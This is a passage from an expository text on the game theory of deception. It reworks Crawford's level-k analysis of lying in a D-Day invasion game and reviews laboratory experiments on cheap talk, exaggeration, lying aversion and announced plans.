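Crawford claims that it is good for naive players when Sophisticated players are common on both sides. The Sophisticated players then randomise in a way that cancels each other's gains from fooling Mortals, and every type of player earns what he would have earned if nobody could send messages. This is correct, but only when there are many more Sophisticated Senders than Crawford's condition suggests.

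### How the naive are protected

Suppose *a* is again 1.4, 70% of each population is Sophisticated, and the Mortals are split three to one. Then 22.5% of Senders are Liars and 7.5% are Truthtellers, and 22.5% of Receivers are Believers and 7.5% are Inverters.

A Receiver is indifferent between the two coasts when the chance of an attack on Calais is 1/2.4, or 41.7%. Mortal Senders, who make up 30% of the population, all attack Calais. The Sophisticated Senders supply the other 11.7 points by going there one time in six. The balance has to hold after each message separately. If they say "Calais" 35% of the time, for example, it works out like this:

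| Message | Mortal Senders using it | Sophisticated Senders using it | How often those Sophisticated Senders attack Calais | How often all Senders using it attack Calais |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Calais" | 7.5% | 24.5% | 24% | 41.7% |
| "Normandy" | 22.5% | 45.5% | 13% | 41.7% |

The same reasoning applies to Receivers. A Sender is indifferent between the coasts if 41.7% of all Receivers guard Normandy. After the message "Calais", Inverters guard Normandy, and Sophisticated Receivers bring the total to 41.7% by guarding it 49% of the time. After "Normandy", Believers guard it instead. They outnumber Inverters, so Sophisticated Receivers guard it only 27% of the time.

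A Liar who says "Normandy" and lands at Calais therefore wins 1.4 with probability 0.417, for an average of 0.583. Truthtellers and Sophisticated Senders also earn 0.583, and every type of Receiver loses 0.583. The message reveals something about the Sender's type but nothing about where he will land. A Sender who says "Calais" is Sophisticated with probability 77%, and one who says "Normandy" with probability 67%.

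The protection is a side effect, because the Sophisticated players are only trying to avoid being exploited by each other. It is also modest, since a Believer still loses 0.583, though that is much better than the 1.04 he lost in the Fortitude example. Truthtellers also gain, while Liars do slightly worse than the 0.63 they earned in that example.

This equilibrium is also harder for the players to work out than the Fortitude equilibrium, where they only had to rule out inferior plans. Here each side's probabilities must make the other side exactly indifferent, and Crawford doubts that people reason this way in a new situation. The naive are protected only if the Sophisticated are very good at this reasoning or have had enough practice to reach the equilibrium by trial and error.

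### How many rational Senders it takes

According to Crawford's 2001 slides, when Believers outnumber Inverters, this equilibrium requires that Believers make up less than 1/(1 + *a*) of the Receivers and that *s* exceed *at*.

The condition on Believers is right. When a Sender says "Normandy", all the Believers guard Normandy. If Believers make up more than 41.7% of Receivers, the Sender can then attack Calais and earn more than 0.583, whatever the Sophisticated Receivers do.

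The condition on Senders is too weak. Let *y* again be the probability that a Sophisticated Sender says "Calais", and *l* the share of Liars.

1. After "Calais", the Truthtellers all attack Calais. To bring the chance of an attack there down to 1/(1 + *a*), enough Sophisticated Senders must say "Calais" and go to Normandy. This is possible only if *ys* is at least *at*.
2. After "Normandy", the Liars all attack Calais. By the same reasoning, (1 − *y*)*s* must be at least *al*.
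3. So *y* must lie between *at*/*s* and 1 − *al*/*s*. Adding the two requirements gives *s* ≥ *a*(*t* + *l*). Since *t* + *l* is 1 − *s*, this means that *s* must be at least *a*/(1 + *a*).

The conclusion also follows without any algebra about messages. All Mortal Senders attack Calais, so if they make up more than 41.7% of Senders, the overall rate of attacks on Calais is above 41.7% whatever the other Senders do.

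When 70% of Senders are Sophisticated, *y* can be anything from 0.15 to 0.55. But when *a* = 1.4 and there are three Liars for every Truthteller, Crawford's condition already holds with 26% Sophisticated Senders, while the equilibrium exists only if there are at least 58%.

This check and the equilibria below are independent calculations from Crawford's payoffs, not published results. The publication list on Crawford's website links to a correction for a 2001 paper but shows none for the 2003 paper. In his 2019 slides, Crawford repeats the claim for populations in which Sophisticated players have "high population frequencies". This is accurate if "high" means above 58% for the Senders, but not if it means above 26%.

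### Between the two conditions

Suppose the Senders are 45% Liars, 15% Truthtellers and 40% Sophisticated, and the Receivers are 30% Believers, 10% Inverters and 60% Sophisticated. These proportions meet Crawford's conditions, since 0.40 exceeds 1.4 × 0.15 = 0.21 and 0.30 is below 0.417. Crawford would therefore predict that everyone earns the no-message value, but this can't happen because 60% of the Senders are Mortals heading for Calais.

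In one equilibrium, sophisticated Senders say "Calais" with probability 0.525 and attack Normandy whichever message they send. Sophisticated Receivers guard Calais with probability 2/3 if they hear "Calais" and always guard it if they hear "Normandy."

- **The Receiver after "Calais".** The Senders who say it are the Truthtellers (0.15), who attack Calais, and 0.525 × 0.40 = 0.21 Sophisticated Senders, who attack Normandy. Guarding Normandy risks 1.4 × 0.15 = 0.21, and guarding Calais risks 0.21. He is indifferent, so he is willing to randomise.
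- **The Receiver after "Normandy".** Now there are 0.45 Liars going to Calais and 0.19 Sophisticated Senders going to Normandy. Guarding Normandy risks 0.63 and guarding Calais only 0.19, so he guards Calais.
- **The Sender's message.** If he says "Normandy" and goes there, he wins against the Inverters and all the Sophisticated Receivers, which is worth 0.10 + 0.60 = 0.70. If he says "Calais" and goes to Normandy, he wins against the Believers and two thirds of the Sophisticated, which is worth 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70.
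- **The Sender's target.** Normandy is open to 70% of his attacks whichever message he sends, and Calais to 30%. Attacking Calais is therefore worth 1.4 × 0.30 = 0.42, so he prefers Normandy.

These proportions allow no other equilibrium. Since more than 41.7% of all attacks fall on Calais, there must be at least one message after which the Receiver always guards Calais. That message must be "Normandy". If it were "Calais", every Sophisticated Sender would say "Calais" and take 0.90 in Normandy, and there are too many of them for always guarding Calais to be the Receiver's best response. Saying "Normandy" secures the Sender 0.70, so he is willing to say "Calais" as well only if the Receiver randomises as described.

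In this equilibrium, Sophisticated Receivers have neutralised the message, but a Sophisticated Sender still has an advantage. He earns 0.70, while a Liar and a Truthteller now earn 0.42 each, because he alone goes to the coast that is usually open. The rational Senders' gains still come from naive players' losses. Believers lose 0.84 and Inverters lose 0.40, which is, surprisingly, the same as Sophisticated Receivers lose.

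### A Sender with no reason to randomise

Crawford lists another kind of equilibrium for populations where Sophisticated Senders are too common for the Fortitude equilibrium and Believers make up more than 1/(1 + *a*) of the Receivers. In it, only the Sender's message is random. He sometimes says "Calais" and attacks Normandy, and sometimes says "Normandy" and attacks Calais. The Sophisticated Receiver always guards Calais.

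In this example, the Senders are the same as before, but the Receivers are 45% Believers, 15% Inverters and 40% Sophisticated. If Sophisticated Receivers always guard Calais, saying "Calais" and attacking Normandy earns 0.85, while saying "Normandy" and attacking Calais earns 0.63. The first plan earns more, so this Sender should say "Calais" every time. Crawford's payoff table gives the Sender's earnings as a weighted average of these two unequal amounts.

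He defends the randomisation by saying that it "punishes" a Sophisticated Receiver for leaving Calais open, which allows the Sender to earn more. This would hold if the Sender could commit in advance to a mixture of messages, but the Receiver hears a single message and never observes the probability behind it. A Sender who said "Calais" every time would therefore gain, and if all Sophisticated Senders did so, the Receiver would want to guard Normandy after hearing "Calais".

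Letting the Receiver randomise as well solves the problem. Suppose that after "Calais" he guards it only 45% of the time. Saying "Calais" and attacking Normandy is then worth 0.45 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.63, the same as saying "Normandy" and attacking Calais. Attacking Calais after saying "Calais" would earn only 0.52, and attacking Normandy after saying "Normandy" only 0.55, so the Sender has no better plan. The Receiver is willing to randomise if *ys* = *at*, which again makes *y* 0.525. (Crawford's table has *t*/(*as*) where this condition gives *at*/*s*.)

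After the repair, a Sophisticated Sender does no better than a Liar, although Crawford says that he keeps a smaller advantage in this region. Crawford also says that these equilibria approach the neighbouring ones, such as the Fortitude equilibrium, as the proportions approach the boundary. This still holds for the Sender's behaviour, since he says "Calais" almost every time near the boundary, but the Receiver's behaviour jumps at the boundary.

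The table below shows the average payoffs when *a* is 1.4, the Mortals on both sides are split three to one, and both sides have the same share of Sophisticated players. The first two rows are the pure equilibria from Crawford's list, the third is the repaired version of his equilibrium, and the fourth is an equilibrium of the kind found between the two conditions.

| Sophisticated share | Sophisticated Sender gains | Liar gains | Truthteller gains | Sophisticated Receiver loses | Inverter loses | Believer loses |
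|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 | 1.09 |
| 25% | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 1.04 |
| 40% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Believers do not become steadily safer as the share of rational players rises. They lose slightly more when 40% of players are Sophisticated than when 10% are, because some Sophisticated Senders still join the Liars in announcing Normandy and landing at Calais. Believers do much better at 50%, when Sophisticated Senders no longer land at Calais, and are fully protected once the share reaches about 58%.

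These corrections don't change Crawford's main idea that if enough players on both sides are rational, nobody profits from anybody's naivety and cheap talk becomes harmless again. They also leave the pure equilibria unchanged, including the one he uses to explain D-Day. But they contradict the suggestion that this protection begins roughly where the Fortitude equilibrium ends.

### Do naive players persist?

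The proportions of the types are fixed throughout this analysis. But Believers lose more than anyone else in every row of the table except the last, so one would expect them to learn, copy more successful players or leave the game. If they all did, Crawford's explanation of lying would apply only temporarily.

His answer draws on the evolutionary model in Conlisk's *Costly Predation and the Distribution of Competence* (2001). In the model, members of a population prey on one another, and the competence to do so is costly to acquire. Conlisk shows by example how "tricksters" and "suckers" might coexist in the long run. A third type, the Avoider, knows enough not to be cheated but does not cheat anyone.

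An invented example shows why none of the three types needs to take over. Suppose a Trickster takes 1 from every Sucker he meets, and no other meeting changes anyone's payoff. Learning to trick costs 0.5, learning to avoid tricks costs 0.2, and being a Sucker costs nothing.

When nearly everyone is a Sucker, Tricksters do best. When nearly everyone is a Trickster, Avoiders do best. When nearly everyone is an Avoider, Suckers do best, because they face few Tricksters and keep the 0.2 that Avoiders give up. The three types do equally well when 20% of the population are Tricksters, 50% are Avoiders and 30% are Suckers. A Trickster then gains 0.3 on average but gives up 0.5, an Avoider gives up 0.2, and a Sucker loses an average of 0.2 to Tricksters, so each has a net loss of 0.2.

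When the cost of learning to trick rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the share of Tricksters stays at exactly 20%, while the share of Suckers rises to 40% and that of Avoiders falls to 40%. The share of Tricksters has to make Suckers and Avoiders equally well off, and neither of those types bears the cost of learning to trick. Conlisk proves a more general result, which he calls curious, that in a mixed equilibrium of a symmetric zero-sum game, raising the cost of some levels of competence does not change the fraction of the population at those levels. The logic is the same as in the invasion game, where the Allies' probability of attacking Calais has to keep the Germans indifferent. By this logic, making deception harder to learn would leave the number of deceivers unchanged and increase the number of victims for each of them.

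The shares in this example could stay constant at the resting point, but they won't necessarily reach it. Under the standard model of imitation, in which each type grows in proportion to how much better than average it does, they circle around that point without settling on it.

Crawford conjectures that something similar would happen in his own model. When Sophisticated players are rare, they do better than Mortals, so their share should grow until the population is in or near the region where everyone earns the same. The two types could then coexist indefinitely, which would justify assuming that both exist.

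Coexistence is plausible, because nothing drives the Mortals out where all types earn the same. But if being Sophisticated has any cost, a population can't settle inside that region, because the Mortals there earn just as much without that cost. At most it could settle near the edge, which is why Crawford adds that the outcome depends on costs. The edge is at 58% Sophisticated Senders, rather than 26% as he thought.

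How the population would reach that region is less clear than the conjecture suggests. At a Sophisticated share of 40%, a Liar earns as much as a Sophisticated Sender, and an Inverter loses no more than a Sophisticated Receiver. If careful thinking lowers payoffs even slightly, the shares of Liars and Inverters should grow from there. The shares of Truthtellers and Believers would shrink, and if Inverters came to outnumber Believers, a Sender would do better by telling the truth. The population might settle somewhere, or it might cycle between periods when lying works and periods when telling the truth does. Determining which would happen requires a model of how the shares change, and Crawford leaves that open.

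In *Coevolution of deception and preferences*, the economists Yuval Heller and Erik Mohlin (2020) model how preferences evolve along with the ability to deceive. Each individual has a level of cognitive sophistication and a set of preferences, which need not match what helps the individual survive. Higher levels take more resources. In some meetings, the individual with the higher level can deceive the other about their preferences and intentions. In the rest, both see each other's preferences. Their main result is that essentially only efficient outcomes can be stable, despite the deception.

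That result offers little guidance about D-Day, because every outcome of a zero-sum game has the same total payoff. A 2014 draft of the paper comes closer to Crawford's question. In it, Heller and Mohlin find that everyone has the same ability to deceive in a stable pure outcome, where behaviour is uniform. People with different abilities can coexist in some non-pure outcomes, where behaviour varies.

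This fits the invasion game, which has no pure equilibrium, better than a game in which everyone can settle on one good way to behave. It also gives some support to Crawford's assumption that deceivers and dupes can both last. But all these models require the same kind of encounter to recur many times, with success or failure affecting how people behave later. That may be true for a swindler's victims, but it isn't for a high command facing one invasion, whose officers bring habits of belief they formed elsewhere.

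## Exaggerating facts: the same reasoning tested

Most experiments on level-k deception concern facts rather than plans. The Sender is in Blodget's position, knowing how good a stock is and wanting the investor to think it is somewhat better. In the usual version, the fact is a number, *S*, which only the Sender knows. The Receiver does best by choosing an action equal to *S*, but the Sender wants the action to equal *S* + *b*. Both players know the bias *b*.

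The reasoning again starts from an honest Sender and a trusting Receiver. In Crawford's account, a level-1 Sender expects the Receiver to believe him and reports *S* + *b*, and a level-1 Receiver expects this and subtracts *b*. A level-2 Sender expects the subtraction and reports *S* + 2*b*, and a level-2 Receiver subtracts 2*b*. If the true number *S* is 2 and *b* is 1, Senders at levels 0, 1 and 2 report 2, 3 and 4.

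In the invasion game, one more step of reasoning switches the message between truth and lie, but here it makes the exaggeration larger. An experimenter can therefore estimate a Sender's level from how much he exaggerates. The steps also end if the scale has a maximum. This table gives the messages for a scale from 1 to 5.

| Sender | Messages for *S* = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 when *b* = 1 | Messages when *b* = 2 |
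|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Level 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 | 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 |
| Level 2 | 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 | 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Level 3 | 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 |

When *b* is 2, the level-3 Sender says "5" whatever *S* is, which is babbling. When *b* is 1, his message reveals only whether *S* is 1, as in the most informative equilibrium. So in this game, unlike the invasion game, three steps of reasoning reach equilibrium.

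### The experiment at Caltech

Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009), in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, had students at the California Institute of Technology play this game with five numbers and a bias of 0, 1 or 2. In the main version, 36 students played 45 rounds in groups of six, changing partners every round. The Sender always sent a message of the form "The number I received is X". A Receiver earned 110 points for choosing the true number, 90 for missing it by one and about 57 for missing it by two. The Sender's payoff had the same form, but was highest when the Receiver chose *S* + *b*.

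The table compares the results with the most informative equilibrium. A correlation of 1 means that two numbers rise together in an exact linear relation, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

| Bias | Correlation of truth and message | Correlation of truth and action | Same, in equilibrium | Receiver's average payoff | Same, in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 101.3 | 110.0 |
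| 1 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0 | 80.6 | 80.8 |

Senders with no bias almost always told the truth. Biased Senders usually reported the truth or something higher, and very rarely said "1". Messages contained less information as bias increased, as Crawford and Sobel's equilibrium theory predicts. When *b* was 2, the theory predicts that messages contain no information, but they still contained some. Economists call this *overcommunication*, meaning that messages are more truthful, and Receivers trust them more, than equilibrium predicts. Behaviour moved only slightly towards equilibrium over the 45 rounds.

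The extra information did not help the Receivers. At a bias of 2, they would have averaged 80.8 points by always choosing 3, slightly more than they earned by listening. The Senders also did worse, averaging 43 points instead of the roughly 49 they would have earned if Receivers had always chosen 3. Wang and colleagues write that payoffs were above equilibrium when the bias was large, but their own figures do not support this. At a bias of 1, the Receivers' actions followed the truth less closely than in the most informative equilibrium, so the evidence for overcommunication comes mainly from the larger bias.

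Crawford's reading of the same data explains why receivers did not benefit from listening. They allowed for some exaggeration but not enough, so they chose higher actions than the messages justified. Senders' messages also contained more truth than equilibrium allows. Both patterns would be expected if senders start from honesty, receivers start from trust, and both stop adjusting too soon.

### How many Senders were at each level?

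Wang and colleagues assigned each Sender the rule that best fitted all of his messages. They classified 18% of Senders as level 0, 25% as level 1, 25% as level 2 and 18% as playing the equilibrium. The other 14% were Sophisticated, meaning they responded optimally to what the Receivers in the experiment actually did.

These percentages are based on 28 people, the classified Senders from the main version and an earlier version combined. In the main version alone, 1 Sender was at level 0, 4 were at level 1, 3 were at level 2, 4 were Sophisticated, 4 matched the equilibrium and 1 fitted no rule. The 4 who matched the equilibrium could equally be level-3 players, since the two rules prescribe the same messages.

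In the earlier version, the same two people played each other throughout, and a third of the Senders were at level 0. The correlation between truth and message was about 0.5 even at a bias of 2. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to repeated play, which gives a Sender a reason to build trust. That explanation is sensible, but it means that a Sender who looks like a naive level-0 player may be honest for strategic reasons.

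Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang had already found overcommunication in a 2006 experiment, with few Senders at level 0 and most of the rest at level 1 or above. They found that *quantal response equilibrium* could also explain their results. In this theory, people have correct beliefs about each other but make mistakes, and they make a mistake less often the more it would reduce their payoff. Li, Özer and Subramanian, in *Are We Strategically Naïve or Guided by Trust and Trustworthiness*, describe a later experiment in which Kawagoe and Takizawa found that only the level-k model consistently explained overcommunication. In that experiment's games, the quantal response theory predicted that messages would be uninformative.

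### What eyes and pupils added

Two people can send the same message for different reasons, so Wang and colleagues also recorded where ten of the Senders in the main version looked on the screen. It showed a table of payoffs for every combination of true number and action, and the Senders had to work out the bias from it.

Senders spent 3.8 seconds on the row for the true number and 0.7 seconds on each of the other rows. Since the Receiver didn't know the true number, a Sender thinking through the Receiver's problem should have studied the other rows too. Senders also looked at their own payoffs about 47% longer than at the Receiver's. This fits the idea that people do not fully reason from the other player's position.

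The evidence that Senders' gaze matched their levels is weaker. A level-1 Sender should look at the payoffs for actions *S* and *S* + *b*, and a level-2 Sender should also look one step further along the row. Wang and colleagues scored Senders' gaze against these patterns, correcting for the number of boxes each pattern covers. For five of the six Senders whose messages implied level 1 or 2, the gaze pattern for that level fitted best. But the level-1 pattern fitted best for eight of the nine scored Senders, including all three Sophisticated ones, and the differences between scores were often only 0.01 or 0.02. Looking at the payoffs for *S* and *S* + *b* is also weak evidence of level-1 reasoning, because any Sender trying to find out the bias had to compare them.

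Pupils widen under mental effort, stress and emotional arousal. Just after a biased Sender chose a message, his pupils were about 2% larger for each point by which the message differed from the truth. The bias alone had no such effect. Lying therefore seems to cause some psychological strain even when sending the message costs nothing, but pupil size doesn't show whether the strain comes from guilt or hard thinking.

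Wang and colleagues favour the difficulty of planning a lie over guilt as the explanation for why Senders don't lie more. One reason is that Senders who looked more at the Receiver's payoffs lied by larger amounts, 0.88 points on average against 0.71. Wang and colleagues argue that if guilt restrained people, those who paid attention to the other player's losses should have lied less. However, someone planning an effective lie also has to study the Receiver's payoffs, so the comparison doesn't rule out guilt in other Senders.

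A statistical model that combined the Senders' messages with their gaze guessed the true number wrongly at most 40% of the time. The actual Receivers guessed wrongly 58.5% of the time when the bias was 1 and 77.9% when it was 2. *Pinocchio's Pupil* (2010), the published version, estimates that a Receiver with such a model would gain 16 to 21%. Senders who knew that someone was using their gaze could learn to look at the wrong row.

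### Lying costs and credulous listeners

A Sender might inflate only a little because he dislikes lying, or a lot because he knows part of his audience is gullible. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani studied both possibilities in 2007, without assuming that anyone stops reasoning early. These explanations are hard to tell from level-k reasoning, as a simple version shows. Suppose the scale has no top or bottom and each player loses the square of the distance between the action and his ideal.

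**Lying costs.** Suppose that a Sender who inflates by *x* also suffers a loss of *kx*², where *k* measures how much he dislikes lying.

1. If Receivers always subtract *c*, a Sender who adds *x* gets the action *S* + *x* − *c*. His total loss is (*x* − *c* − *b*)² + *kx*².
2. This loss is smallest when (*x* − *c* − *b*) + *kx* = 0.
3. In equilibrium the Receivers subtract exactly what the Sender adds, so *x* = *c*. That gives *c* = *b*/*k*.

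**Credulous Receivers.** Suppose lying carries no penalty, but a share *q* of the Receivers believe every message. The rest are rational and subtract *c* from each message.

1. The Sender's average loss is *q*(*x* − *b*)² + (1 − *q*)(*x* − *c* − *b*)².
2. It is smallest when *x* = *b* + (1 − *q*)*c*.
3. The rational Receivers again subtract what the Sender adds, which gives *c* = *b*/*q*.

| Explanation | Sender adds | Whom the message misleads |
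|---|---|---|
| Level-1 Sender | *b* | level-0 Receivers, who choose *b* too high; level-2 Receivers, who choose *b* too low |
| Lying cost *k* | *b*/*k* | nobody |
| Credulous share *q* | *b*/*q* | credulous Receivers, who choose *b*/*q* too high |

A Sender who adds 2*b* could therefore be at level 2, have a lying cost of *k* = ½, or be facing an audience in which half believe everything. In the last case, the credulous half end up at *S* + 2*b*, which is further than the Sender wanted. He accepts this because the other half discount what he says.

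Receivers' behaviour helps to separate these explanations. If lying costs were the only cause of inflated messages, Receivers would know how much Senders inflate and correct for it exactly. The Caltech Receivers corrected too little, so an aversion to lying can be at most part of the explanation there. The assumption that some Receivers are credulous fits better, and is close to what Crawford assumed when he mixed Believers with Sophisticated Receivers.

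There is independent evidence that people are averse to lying. In a 2005 experiment, Uri Gneezy found that people avoided lies that would cost the other player a lot. They were also less willing to gain an advantage by lying than to gain the same advantage by simply choosing it. Researchers still dispute how much of overcommunication this aversion explains.

### Trust or limited reasoning?

Li and colleagues compare the two kinds of theory on the same data, from an experiment in which a supplier tells a retailer how strong the demand for a product is. Demand is a whole number from 10 to 80, each equally likely. The retailer then decides how much effort to put into selling the product, and the effort level that is best for him on average equals the demand he expects. The supplier always gains from more effort, whatever the demand, and can send any message without penalty. The retailer should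 therefore ignore the message and always choose 45, the average demand.

This game separates the theories because the supplier always wants the retailer's estimate to be higher. A level-1 supplier expects to be believed and always says "80". A level-1 retailer ignores "80" but believes "79", which he thinks only an honest supplier would say. A level-2 supplier therefore always says "79", a level-3 supplier says "78", and so on. Retailers believe every message up to some threshold and ignore those above it.

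The rival model is based on trust. Its suppliers dislike lying, and they dislike bigger lies more. Extra effort sells more when demand is strong, so suppliers are more tempted to exaggerate when true demand is higher, and each reports the true figure multiplied by a fixed factor, up to a maximum of 80. Retailers give every message some weight. A retailer with no trust who hears "70" thinks demand could be anything from 10 to 70 and chooses 40, while one with complete trust chooses 70. By contrast, a level-k retailer who hears "70" can choose only 70 or 45.

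In the three main sessions, 36 people took turns as supplier and retailer. The correlation between the truth and the message was 0.66, and between the message and the retailer's effort 0.36, although standard theory predicts zero for both. The trust model described individual choices better than the level-k model did. On decisions that the researchers had not used to fit the models, its average squared error was 306 for suppliers and 174 for retailers, compared with 355 and 194 for the level-k model.

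Fitting the level-k model to the retailers also required putting 30 of the 36 in a group that believed messages only up to 46. Taken literally, this places them at level 34, which is many steps of reasoning. Li and colleagues allow for people who think in larger jumps, since anyone who sees why "80" is worthless can soon see that "79" is not much better. With that allowance, however, the model no longer predicts where people should stop.

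Li and colleagues conclude that trust and trustworthiness are the dominant explanation. The evidence against threshold behaviour is good, but the names they give their types are more flattering than the estimates warrant. The estimated level of trust was zero for 22 of the 36 retailers. Those retailers assumed that every message was inflated and discounted it accordingly, which sounds like suspicion. The largest group of suppliers, 20 of the 36, multiplied the true demand by 2.5, so they reported 80 whenever demand was 32 or more. In those cases, about two thirds of the total, they did exactly what a level-1 liar would do.

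Combining the models helped somewhat. When Li and colleagues added threshold types to the trust model, those types described 5 retailers and 1 supplier better. When they gave level-k suppliers a dislike of lying, the model described the suppliers' past choices almost as well as the trust model did, but predicted new choices much less accurately. In two further sessions, suppliers had to calculate their own profits before sending a message, and their average exaggeration rose from 11.8 to 16.6. Either theory can explain the increase, because the calculation may have made suppliers think further ahead or care more about money.

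So a model in which people partly discount messages does better than one in which they believe or disbelieve them completely, but this does not settle why people discount too little. As Li and colleagues point out, even the level-k model predicts partial discounting in the Caltech game, so the results from that game give much less reason to prefer either theory.

### Selfish reasons for telling the truth

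In *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) tried to find out directly why people overcommunicate. At a university in Hong Kong, 160 students played in teams of two. Before each decision, teammates independently wrote what they expected the other side to do and what they thought their team should do, then read each other's answers. Each then made a choice, and a computer picked one of their two choices at random. Students had a reason to write what they really thought, since a persuasive explanation might change their teammate's choice.

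In one of the games, the Sender saw a colour, blue or green, and could say "blue", "green" or "either". The Receiver then chose X, Y or Z. The Sender's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Receiver's choice | Colour is blue | Colour is green |
|---|---|---|
| **X** | 80, 80 | 30, 10 |
| **Y** | 10, 10 | 10, 80 |
| **Z** | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |

In equilibrium, the messages reveal nothing and the Receiver always chooses the safe action Z, for a payoff of 50. Receivers in the experiment averaged 57.6, so they benefited from the messages. When the colour was blue, 93% of the messages were "blue". When it was green, 53% were "either", 43% were falsely "blue" and only 4% were "green". "Either" therefore nearly always meant green, though the most common response to it was still Z.

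A Sender with no moral objection to lying could also have sent those evasive but true messages. If the colour is green and the Receiver takes words literally, "either" leads to Z and pays the Sender 50. Lying leads to X and pays 30, and saying "green" leads to Y and pays 10. Lafky and colleagues report that most truthful messages in this game were best responses to what the Senders said they expected.

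Two other comparisons support their view that beliefs matter more than scruples. In one task, the students rolled two dice and were asked to report the lower number. They received more money for a higher report and had no opponent to deceive. Their honesty about the dice poorly predicted their honesty in the game. Each team also knew whether the current round would count towards its opponents' earnings, but this made no detectable difference to how it communicated.

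However, little of the truth-telling in the colour game has to be explained by conscience. Nearly all of the fully informative true messages came from rounds in which the colour was blue, when the two sides wanted the same thing. The result shows that truthful messages are poor evidence of honesty, but a game in which telling the truth always lowered the sender's payoff would be a harder test of how honest people are.

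A true message can also be an attempt to deceive. Using Gneezy's experiment, in which the Sender has two possible messages, Sutter (2009) found that a significant proportion of Senders told the truth because they expected the Receiver to disbelieve them. This is the same double bluff as Kongming's. Researchers who count every true message as honest will therefore overestimate honesty, so they also need to ask what the Sender expected. *Who's the deceiver?*, by Blazquiz-Pulido, Polonio and Bilancini, studies such intentions in a preregistered experiment.

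### From facts to plans

These experiments are fairly good evidence for Crawford's assumption that many people start from the literal meaning of a message and adjust too little for the other side's motives. They are much weaker evidence of how many Liars, Truthtellers, Believers and Inverters there would be in the invasion game.

If the Senders in the main Caltech experiment played the invasion game, those at levels 0 and 2 would be Truthtellers and those at level 1 would be Liars, which gives 4 of each. If the 4 Senders who matched the equilibrium were really at level 3, there would be 8 Liars to 4 Truthtellers. Crawford's main illustration assumes three Liars for every Truthteller, and the guessing games implied more than ten Liars for every Truthteller. The samples are tiny, and misjudging a Sender's level by one is enough to reverse the prediction in the invasion game.

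The partial discounting that Li and colleagues found has no obvious equivalent either. A retailer who half believes a forecast can order half as much extra stock, but a general who half believes "Calais" has to decide where to put his army. Unless he can split it, the same doubts may lead him to act like a Believer or like an Inverter.

An aversion to lying also works differently when the message is about a plan, because the Sender can avoid lying by doing what he announced. People may feel bound to carry out a plan they have announced, an obligation that doesn't arise with messages about facts.

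The Hong Kong students also played a game about intentions, and their results are the best reason for caution. The Sender announced heads or tails, and then each side chose one. The Sender wanted the choices to match and the Receiver wanted them to differ. In equilibrium each side averages 30 points. The Receivers, who had profited from messages about colours, averaged 30.6, which is not significantly different. Senders chose heads after 75% of the announcements of heads and 73% of the announcements of tails, so Receivers could learn practically nothing from the announcements.

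The players' written explanations show that many of them expected the other side to behave in ways that equilibrium rules out, and most of their choices were best responses to those expectations. The results can still look like babbling because, if some Senders lie while others tell the truth, and some Receivers believe the message while others invert it, their choices can cancel out and leave an average close to equilibrium.

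## Lies about planned actions in the laboratory

The Hong Kong students who announced heads or tails had opposed interests, but in most experiments on announced plans the players can also gain from each other. A Sender in these games therefore sometimes wants to tell the truth about his plan and be believed.

### When an announced plan is credible

The standard example is the *stag hunt*. Two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can catch only together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. These payoffs, with the Sender's first, come from Ellingsen and Östling (2009), in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*

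| | Receiver hunts stag | Receiver hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Sender hunts hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Hunting the stag together is an equilibrium, and so is hunting hares. Both players prefer the stag equilibrium, but hunting the stag is risky. If the Receiver thinks the Sender will hunt the stag with probability *q*, his expected payoff is 9*q* from hunting the stag and 7 + *q* from hunting hares, so the stag is the better choice only if *q* is greater than 7/8.

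Suppose the Sender says "stag". In 1988 the economist Joseph Farrell proposed asking whether a Sender would want to carry out his plan if the Receiver believed it. Here he would, because a Receiver who believes him hunts the stag, and the Sender then gets 9 by hunting it too and only 8 by hunting a hare. Game theorists call such a message *self-committing*. Farrell concluded that a single free message is enough to get both players to hunt the stag.

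Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that a Sender who has decided to hunt the hare also wants the Receiver to hunt the stag, since this raises the Sender's payoff from 7 to 8. Such a Sender would therefore also say "stag", so the Receiver can't learn from the message what the Sender will do. A *self-signalling* message is one that the Sender wants the Receiver to believe only when it is true.

If Aumann's Sender expects the Receiver to believe him, he should give up the hare and take the 9. His plan makes sense only if he doubts that his message will work. In 1996, Farrell and Matthew Rabin acknowledged that Aumann's objection had force but still expected talk to help.

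The experiments that Ellingsen and Östling survey suggest that both sides are partly right. Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001) let both players send messages in two stag hunts. In one, the safe choice paid the same whatever the other player did, so someone who had chosen it gained nothing by misleading his partner. Messages raised the rate of successful stag hunts in that game from 2% to 70%. In the other, a more standard stag hunt, the rate with messages was only 19%. But Charness (2000) found a rate of 86% in three versions of the game when only one player sent messages, so Aumann's problem does not always prevent cooperation.

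An announced attack in the invasion game fails both tests. If the Germans believe "Calais", they guard Calais, and the Allies then want to attack Normandy. And if the Allies really are going to Calais, they hope that the Germans will not believe them.

### A slight preference for truth

Ellingsen and Östling apply level-k reasoning to games in which players send messages about their planned actions. Their level-0 player acts at random and ignores messages. They also assume that a player tells the truth unless a lie would increase his payoff. A level-0 Sender does not know how messages affect payoffs, so he tells the truth, and a level-1 Receiver believes him.

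1. A level-1 Sender thinks the Receiver will choose at random. The stag is worth 4.5 to him and the hare 7.5, so he hunts the hare. He says so, because he sees nothing to gain from lying.
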